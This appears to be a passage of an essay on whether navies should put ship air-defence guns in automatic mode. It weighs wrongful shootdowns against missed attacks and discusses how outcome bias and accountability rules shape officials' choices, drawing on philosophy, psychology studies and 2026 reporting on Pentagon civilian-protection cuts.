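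Lee grounds the limits on governments partly in their legitimacy. A state that forbids private revenge and claims the sole right to punish must take care to identify wrongdoers correctly. If the right to shoot at aircraft carries the same duty, a navy should demand careful identification whether a sailor or a computer decides to fire.

### Who meant to kill?

In *No, capital punishment is not morally required* (2005), Steiker accepts that governments have special duties, but argues that killing on purpose differs morally from causing death recklessly or even knowingly. She compares the state with a mother who fails to protect her child from a violent boyfriend. If the boyfriend murders the child, the mother may be guilty of a serious crime, but not of intentional murder unless she wanted the child to die.

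This is a strong reply about executions, which are deliberate, but it gives little reason to keep a gun on standby. The captain wants neither the passengers nor the sailors to die, and knowingly risks lives with either setting. *Killing in Good Conscience*, another reply to Sunstein and Vermeule, warns that their logic would also justify other injustices by the state. That worry, too, applies better to deliberate harm than to an accident.

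The enemy's intent to kill is a good reason to condemn the enemy more than the captain, but not to count the sailors' deaths for less when choosing the gun's setting. The enemy's guilt does not reduce what a navy owes its crew, just as a burglar's guilt does not excuse a guard who fell asleep. The same reasoning applies to officials who blame the enemy for their own side's stray missiles.

A better reason to weigh the deaths unequally is that sailors have accepted some danger and airline passengers have not. This supports giving more weight to civilian deaths, whoever causes them. It would not justify an official's decision to keep a city's air defences slow, because an enemy missile would kill civilians there too.

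### What a full count of deaths includes

Someone who cares only about consequences may still treat two kinds of error differently. Sunstein and Vermeule give the example of criminal courts, which would rather acquit several guilty people than convict an innocent one. They think this preference can be justified if false convictions do more harm overall than false acquittals. That justification doesn't depend on classing convictions as acts and acquittals as omissions.

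The Office of Technology Assessment describes a military example. Navy fighters defending an aircraft carrier treat an unidentified approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show otherwise, because one attacker could cripple the ship. Defenders of a large area assume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly, because later layers of defence can still stop it if it is hostile. Shooting down a friend is equally bad in both places, but the rules differ because letting an enemy through is much worse near the carrier.

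Several other differences could change the number of deaths that follow from automating a ship's gun.

| Difference | Which way it points | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The defender can correct its own system | Towards automation, if somebody finds and fixes the faults | Lowers *S* over time |
| The same fault can affect every ship at once | Against automation | Can raise *S* and lower *E* |
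| A wrongful shootdown can start or widen a war | Against automation | Raises *S* |
| An undefended target invites attack | Towards automation | Raises *E* |
| Friendly fire makes crews hesitate and allies withdraw | Against automation | Raises *S* |

An automatic gun that causes more deaths than it prevents at first can still prevent more overall if engineers correct its errors. In the earlier example of the crowded strait, automatic mode prevented 80 deaths from enemy attacks per 1,000 patrols but caused 100 through wrongful shots. If the fleet makes 1,000 patrols a year and engineers halve the rate of wrongful shots each year, the gun would cause 100 + 50 + 25 = 175 deaths over three years and prevent 240.

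A shared fault is dangerous because it may cause many accidents before anyone can learn from the first. If 50 ships on patrol each have a 1-in-500 chance of a wrongful shooting, and their errors are independent, there is about a 0.5% chance of two or more wrongful shootings in one round of patrols. If the errors all come from a single software fault that sets off every gun together, there is a 0.2% chance of 50 wrongful shootings. The average is the same, 0.1 per round, but the navy could learn from the independent errors and prevent some of the later ones. A shared fault could also stop every gun from firing, leaving the whole fleet exposed. Crews with the same bad training can also make the same mistake, though probably not all at once.

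Even a small risk of war could outweigh everything else. In the first version of the worked example, automation prevents 80 deaths per 1,000 patrols and adds 40, from two wrongful shootings that kill 20 people each. If 1 in 500 such shootings led to a war that killed 10,000 people, each would cause another 20 deaths on average. Automation would then add 80 deaths, cancelling its benefit. But a successful enemy attack can also start a war, so an official has to count that risk against not automating. A shootdown also does not always widen a conflict. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks after the Vincennes destroyed the airliner.

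Deterrence matters less in this example because the automatic gun already stops most of the harm from attacks. If the sight of the gun persuaded the enemy to attack half as often, it would prevent 90 deaths per 1,000 patrols instead of 80. Some of the deterred attacks might move to a less protected ship. An enemy who knows that the gun fires by itself might also try to trick it into hitting an airliner.

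Officials should include these effects in their estimates of *E* and *S* rather than add a general penalty for deaths caused by their own system. Suppose an official calculates that the risk of war raises the number of deaths caused by the gun from 40 to 60. Automation still prevents 80 deaths, so it is worthwhile. If the official then sets *r* at 3 because "a shootdown could start a war", the same danger is counted twice and the official refuses the gun. Other people can also check an estimate, and it should change when circumstances do. For example, a hotline to a neighbouring government might considerably reduce the risk of war, which would change the estimate but not a fixed penalty.

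### A commander who keeps the slower process

A commander might keep a gun in manual mode even though automatic mode would probably save more people. In the first version of the worked example, 40 more people die per 1,000 patrols as a result. If the estimate already includes the effects above, anyone who holds governments to a single standard would say the commander chose wrongly.

Someone who thinks it worse to do harm than to allow it might defend the commander, because the gun saves only two people for each one it kills. Most philosophers who hold this view accept that killing can be right if it saves enough people, but they tend to be vague about how many. Sunstein and Vermeule cite Shelly Kagan's remark that a low threshold might permit killing one person to save ten. But that threshold applies to a certain death, and a lower one might be reasonable for a small risk of an accident.

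In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter for the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US defence institute, Filler argues that a commander who refuses AI can also have "dirty hands". Leaders with dirty hands are morally responsible for harm even though they had good reason to choose it. In Filler's view, a commander who rejects a more precise but less proven machine may accept "foreseeable and avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety."

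Filler compares the machine with human decisions that may be "slower or less discriminating". A slower crew loses more sailors to enemy attacks, while a less discriminating one also hits more of the wrong aircraft. In that case the manual process both does and allows more harm, so Foot and Quinn's distinction favours the machine too. The two views disagree only when automation adds wrongful deaths.

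Filler also says that a simple, predictable system may be ethically better than an advanced one that nobody understands. The commander could have a good reason to wait if the claim that the machine "would probably save more people" rests on tests in very different conditions. But that is a reason to doubt the estimate, and better tests could remove the doubt.

### Reversing the default

One way to separate a principle from a bias is to test whether an official keeps the same weighting when the default is reversed. Researchers could tell an official that every gun in the fleet is on standby, and ask how many deaths from enemy attack automatic mode must prevent for each death it causes to justify switching it on. They could then describe a fleet with the same risks whose guns are all in automatic mode, and ask how many deaths that mode must prevent for each one it causes to justify leaving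 it on.

| Answer when standby is the default | Answer when automatic is the default | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Counts every death equally |
| 3 | 3 | A stable extra weight on own-system deaths, which could be a principle |
| 3 | 1/3 | A preference for whatever the default is |
| 3 | 1.5 | Some of each |

For the last official, researchers could estimate how much each source contributes. If the default multiplies the underlying weight by some factor in one case and divides it by the same factor in the other, the underlying weight is √(3 × 1.5), or about 2.1, and the factor is √(3/1.5), or about 1.4.

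People often judge the same outcome differently when it is described differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that would kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everybody, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described that option as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. Frances Kamm, who defends the distinction between doing and allowing, replies that such effects don't explain it away, because most people would still refuse to drive over one healthy person to get five others to hospital in time, even though all six stand to lose their lives.

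Philosophers disagree about whether removing a protection does harm or only allows it, which complicates the test. On Foot's account, a captain who switches off an automatic gun only allows the missile to kill the sailors, so the weighting should stay the same after the reversal. Quinn would say that the captain does harm by switching it off. A follower of Quinn could therefore give the sailors' deaths more weight when automatic mode is the default, without being biased. Researchers could avoid the problem by having captains choose a mode on a form before the gun has power, with one option already ticked. The captains would then have no working protection to remove, and the two versions of the test would differ only in which option was ticked.

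An official who gives the same answer whichever box was ticked may not be following the doctrine of doing and allowing. Someone who especially dislikes the idea of being killed by their own protector, an aversion Koehler and Gershoff defend as reasonable, would also answer consistently, as would someone who always expects more blame for a wrongful shot. Asking how much weight the official gives to the same wrongful shot by a crew would help to tell these explanations apart. The crew does harm just as the gun does, so the doctrine can't explain why an official would count the gun's victims three times but not the crew's.

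## Can accountability be arranged so that officials weigh the two losses evenly?

An official who counts every death equally may still have to answer to people who do not, so it could help to change what officials answer for. They can answer only for their results (outcome accountability) or only for how they decided (process accountability). Most organisations mix the two, as Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*.

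### Answering for results

Judging captains by results works badly when disasters are rare. In the first version of the worked example, automatic mode cuts deaths from 100 to 60 per 1,000 patrols, but it raises the number of patrols on which people die from 5 to 7 (5 attacks and 2 wrongful shots). Attacks that the gun partly stops still kill a few sailors, and the wrongful shots add to the fatal incidents. A navy that punished a captain after every fatal incident would therefore more often punish those who had chosen the safer setting.

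Outcome bias adds to the problem. This is the tendency to rate a decision lower because it turned out badly, even when the result reveals nothing new about the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would probably add five years to his life but kills 8% of patients. The students knew these odds, and some versions of the case differed only in whether the man survived.

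Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending.

| Who decided to operate | Study | Rating if the patient lived | Rating if he died | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1988, same people rated both endings | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Physician | 2023, one ending each | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
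| Patient | 1988, same people rated both endings | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Patient | 2023, one ending each | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The 2023 effects are large (*d* = 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient). Even the 44 people who thought they should ignore the outcome rated the decision lower when the man died. Participants rated physicians and patients about equally after a success, but rated physicians lower after a death. If this applies to officials, who also decide for other people, they can expect a good deal of extra criticism when they are unlucky but little extra credit when they are lucky.

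Outcome bias can make either setting look worse, depending on which loss occurs. But Baron and Hershey also found that people rated a gamble lower when they learned that the rejected option would have paid off. That probably does more harm to the official who automates, since it is usually easier to tell which choice would have been better after a wrongful shot than after a successful attack.

Results are still useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. If a missile hits a ship and nobody recorded why its gun was on standby, it is reasonable to suspect carelessness.

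### Answering for the reasoning

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability in 1999 and concluded that it can reduce errors of judgement, leave them unchanged or make them worse. It encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. Otherwise, people may defend what they already believe or say what the audience wants to hear (Beck 2017, interviewing Tetlock). Pentagon officials know that Hegseth wants speed, so asking them to justify their decisions to him would probably produce arguments for speed.

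Many early experiments favoured process accountability. Patil and colleagues list studies in which it made people less likely to persist with failing projects and better at judging probabilities. Later results are more mixed:

- De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability on simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but not on complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on another. Identifying aircraft is often complex in this sense, because a steep descent means one thing near an airport and another beside a warship.
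- Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, had people estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were. In experiments with 144 and 110 people, having to explain some of the estimates did not change accuracy. It only made people less confident in the estimates they had just explained.
- Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a ten-month forecasting contest with 1,850 people and 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy beat those who answered for their reasoning.

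Chang and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The combined forecasts scored 0.277 under outcome accountability, 0.330 under process accountability and 0.297 under a mixture. On questions with two possible answers, these scores are equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of 63%, 59% and 61%. But the written explanations of forecasters under process accountability did more to improve other forecasters' accuracy.

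The forecasting contest is more like intelligence work than commanding a ship, because its forecasters received accuracy scores about three times a month, while a captain may never see an attack or a wrongful shot. A navy could therefore hold analysts accountable for the accuracy of their frequent forecasts and captains for the quality of their reasoning.

### A signed comparison

Before a gun goes to sea, a named official could write and sign a record of the expected deaths with the gun switched on and with it on standby, the evidence for each estimate, and the reasons for the choice. Leaving the gun on standby would then need a signature, just as switching it on would. This should weaken the effect of the default, and it would stop officials from counting one kind of loss while leaving the other vague.

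Suppose an admiral signs such a comparison for a fleet that patrols both the open ocean and a crowded strait. She expects an attack on 1 patrol in 200 in both places. She expects automatic mode to cause a wrongful shot on 1 patrol in 500 on the ocean and 1 in 200 in the strait. Given the death tolls from the worked example, automatic mode would reduce expected deaths on the ocean but increase them in the strait, so she orders automatic mode on the ocean and manual mode in the strait.

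She also records that she would switch to automatic mode in the strait if attacks came on more than 1 patrol in 160, and to manual on the ocean if the gun would hit the wrong target on more than 1 patrol in 250.

| Loss | Likely question without the comparison | Question with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A missile hits a ship in the strait, with its gun in manual | Why was the gun not on automatic? | Did anyone have reason to expect attacks on more than 1 patrol in 160? |
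| A gun on automatic destroys an airliner over the ocean | Why did the captain let a machine fire? | Did anyone have reason to expect wrongful shots on more than 1 patrol in 250? |

If analysts had raised their estimate a week before the missile struck, to 1 attack in 100 patrols, the inquiry would look for whoever failed to pass that on or act on it. If they had no such warning, the inquiry could conclude that the admiral chose reasonably and the sailors were unlucky. The same reasoning would apply to the airliner. The inquiry would not blame the captain in either case just for following the order.

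Investigators can see from the comparison what the admiral knew, so they no longer have a good reason to judge her by the result. This won't remove the bias, because people in the heart-surgery experiments knew the odds and were still biased. Aiyer and colleagues cite research from 2016 in which people relied less on outcomes if they first considered the decision maker's intentions. An inquiry could similarly grade the admiral's document before it hears from the victims' families.

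Officials may also avoid signing a comparison, much as the accountable participants in Tetlock and Boettger's drug experiment tended to put off the decision or pass it on. Delay would otherwise preserve the existing setting, so a navy could give each comparison an expiry date, after which the official's superior has to sign a new one.

### Reviewing decisions not to automate

Inquiries usually follow disasters, so a decision not to automate is rarely reviewed unless a missile gets through. The Pentagon's directive is similarly one-sided, since it does not require anyone to approve a decision to go without an autonomous weapon.

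A navy could review a random sample of decisions of both kinds, including those that ended in a quiet patrol. If it picked 1 patrol in 50, a captain who made ten patrols would have about an 18% chance of at least one review and about a 5% chance of an attack. Most reviews would therefore concern decisions with no disaster to influence the verdict. Reviewers could also grade the file without learning how the patrol ended.

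This would mainly correct a bias towards standby, because the decision to stay on standby would no longer escape review. No experiment with military officers has tested it. It could overcorrect if reviewers assumed that every gun left on manual was a missed opportunity, or if captains switched to automatic to avoid questions.

### Judging the options side by side

Some features are hard to judge without a comparison. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, people who saw only one of two music dictionaries offered more for an undamaged one with 10,000 entries than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover ($24 against $20). People who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 against $19). A torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

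Like the torn cover, a wrongful shot is easy to recognise as bad on its own, but "20 deaths from enemy attacks per 1,000 patrols" means little until one learns that the figure under manual control is 100. Comparing the settings side by side should therefore favour whichever saves more lives.

The heart-surgery results suggest that joint evaluation may also reduce outcome bias. The gaps were smaller in the 1988 study, where the same students rated both endings, and many of them said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The two studies also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

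However, comparing the two losses could make omission bias worse. Aiyer and colleagues note that some studies found a larger omission bias when the same people judged both the act and the omission. A form that sets "the gun kills 40" beside "the enemy kills 100" might draw attention to who does the killing. Officials could reduce this risk by comparing the totals first and the causes afterwards.

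### Near misses and false alarms

A navy that learns only from fatal incidents learns slowly. Suppose a fleet expects 2 wrongful shots per 1,000 patrols, along with 40 near misses in which the computer briefly treats a harmless aircraft as a threat. Engineers then install a fix that should halve both. If the fix did nothing, the fleet would still have about a 41% chance of seeing at most one wrongful shot over the next 1,000 patrols, but less than a 0.05% chance of seeing 20 or fewer near misses.

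The crew can collect such records safely in manual mode by logging the computer's recommendations. The log would include harmless aircraft that the computer might have shot down in automatic mode. Drills with simulated missiles could show how often the crew reacts too late. Together, the log and the drills would give the admiral much better estimates for her comparison.

A lopsided record of near misses would introduce a new bias. According to Brindel, the Navy repeatedly reminded its captains of a near miss with an Iranian airliner before the attack on the Stark. If captains hear only about airliners they nearly shot down, and never about missiles that nearly got through, they will learn to fear one loss more than the other. False alarms also need context, because a gun that never raises one might be failing to detect real missiles.

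### Protecting people who report

Crews will not report near misses if each report can end a career. Civil aviation has partly solved this problem. In 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier, but word of it had not reached the TWA pilots. In 1976, the United States set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report to their regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

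The American military does something similar after accidents. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use statements given under that promise to discipline the witnesses. A separate investigation gathers evidence for disciplinary action.

Protected reports would help with both losses, since a sailor could admit to misreading an airliner or to sleeping through a missile drill. They might also encourage the attitude to failure that was associated with fewer defensive decisions in the German survey. The main danger is that people will use a report to excuse carelessness. Aviation's exceptions limit this danger, but they also end protection when somebody dies, which is when an official is most tempted to hide something.

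### Investigators outside the chain of command

Senior officers who investigate a captain may have set the policy the captain followed, which would give them a reason to blame the captain for either loss, as Brindel complained after the Stark. An outside investigator can ask who chose the default, who bought the gun and who ignored the near misses. In US civil aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and a different agency writes the rules. Britain's Defence Safety Authority investigates military accidents and is independent of the commands involved.

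Outsiders can also fail, because they may not understand the equipment, are as prone to outcome bias as anyone else, and depend on the military for classified records. An investigator whom a minister can dismiss is not very independent. Insiders also don't always protect themselves. In the Gettysburg inquiry, a senior admiral admitted his own part in the failure.

### When the form protects the official

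The main objection to process rules is that officials can comply with them without weighing the two losses. An official could fill in the comparison after making up their mind, adjust the assumed attack rate until the result favours the preferred setting, and produce the signed form if people die. The form would then reduce blame for either loss without improving the choice.

A fair amount of evidence supports this objection. Patil and colleagues warn that the early experiments overstated the benefits of process accountability, because participants didn't know which procedures their evaluators favoured and so had to think. Employees usually do know, so they can follow accepted practice even when it is poor. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals, accountability sometimes led people to stress information acceptable to the colleagues they answered to, at the expense of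 the most accurate information.

Longer explanations can also be worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) found in *Accountability* that people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details. An admiral who pads her comparison of the two losses to look thorough may estimate them less accurately.

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested accountability as a remedy for relying too heavily on automated aids. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) reports that imposing accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

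Stephenson and Gersen (2023) argue in *Over-Accountability* that accountability can backfire even when it works as intended. An admiral might know from classified intelligence that automatic mode is safer, but choose standby because the people judging her can't see the intelligence and would blame her for a wrongful shot.

The objection is strongest against a form that nobody checks. If an admiral writes "1 attack in 200 patrols", others can score that forecast against the record of a whole fleet, even if one ship's record proves little. They can also use near-miss logs to test her figure for wrongful shots. The forecasting contest also suggests that written reasoning is useful to people other than its author, so a written comparison of the two losses might help the next admiral even if it did little for the one who signed it.

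### What the American military does now

The Pentagon has some of these measures for autonomous weapons. Many of the weapons need senior approval, and staff can audit the technology. The Senate committee's draft would add a repository of near misses. However, recent changes have weakened the military's ability to investigate harm to civilians.

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, set up in 2023, shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). It also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Defence officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents, such as the American attack in February 2026 that killed more than 150 people at a school in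 Minab, Iran. Wes Bryant, who was pushed out as the center's chief of harm assessments, said the Pentagon had kept the center mostly "to be able to say they are following the law". If he is right, the paperwork objection applies to the center as a whole.

Senior commanders all wanted to keep the wider civilian protection programme intact when Hegseth polled them in 2025 (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*). In July 2026, members of Congress warned that the administration might be breaking the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). By August, the department was considering restoring part of what had been cut. In September, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, part of an effort it had co-founded (Allam and Rose,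 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

The military still publishes some figures on civilian deaths. In its annual report, it acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, 2026, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*). It also praised the department's "strong record of compliance with the law of war" (Human Rights Watch, 2026, *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings*). Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, found that the report did not account for dozens of victims.

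Outside oversight has weakened but continues. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the administration has fired inspectors general, who audit government departments. The Pentagon's current inspector general became the lead watchdog for the war with Iran on 12 May 2026, more than ten weeks after it began, and has since sent Congress a first quarterly report, *Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

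Most of these changes concern air strikes, and none directly affects a ship's gun. But they could make officials less cautious about any weapon that mainly endangers foreign civilians. In the earlier example of a gun that hits a foreign fishing boat after a warning, people had a 75% chance of learning of the deaths, and *r* was one third. If having fewer investigators cut that chance to 25%, *r* would fall to one ninth. The deaths of the ship's own sailors would be as visible as before, because the navy would know they were missing. An official concerned only with blame would then switch on the gun even if it killed almost nine people for each one it saved.
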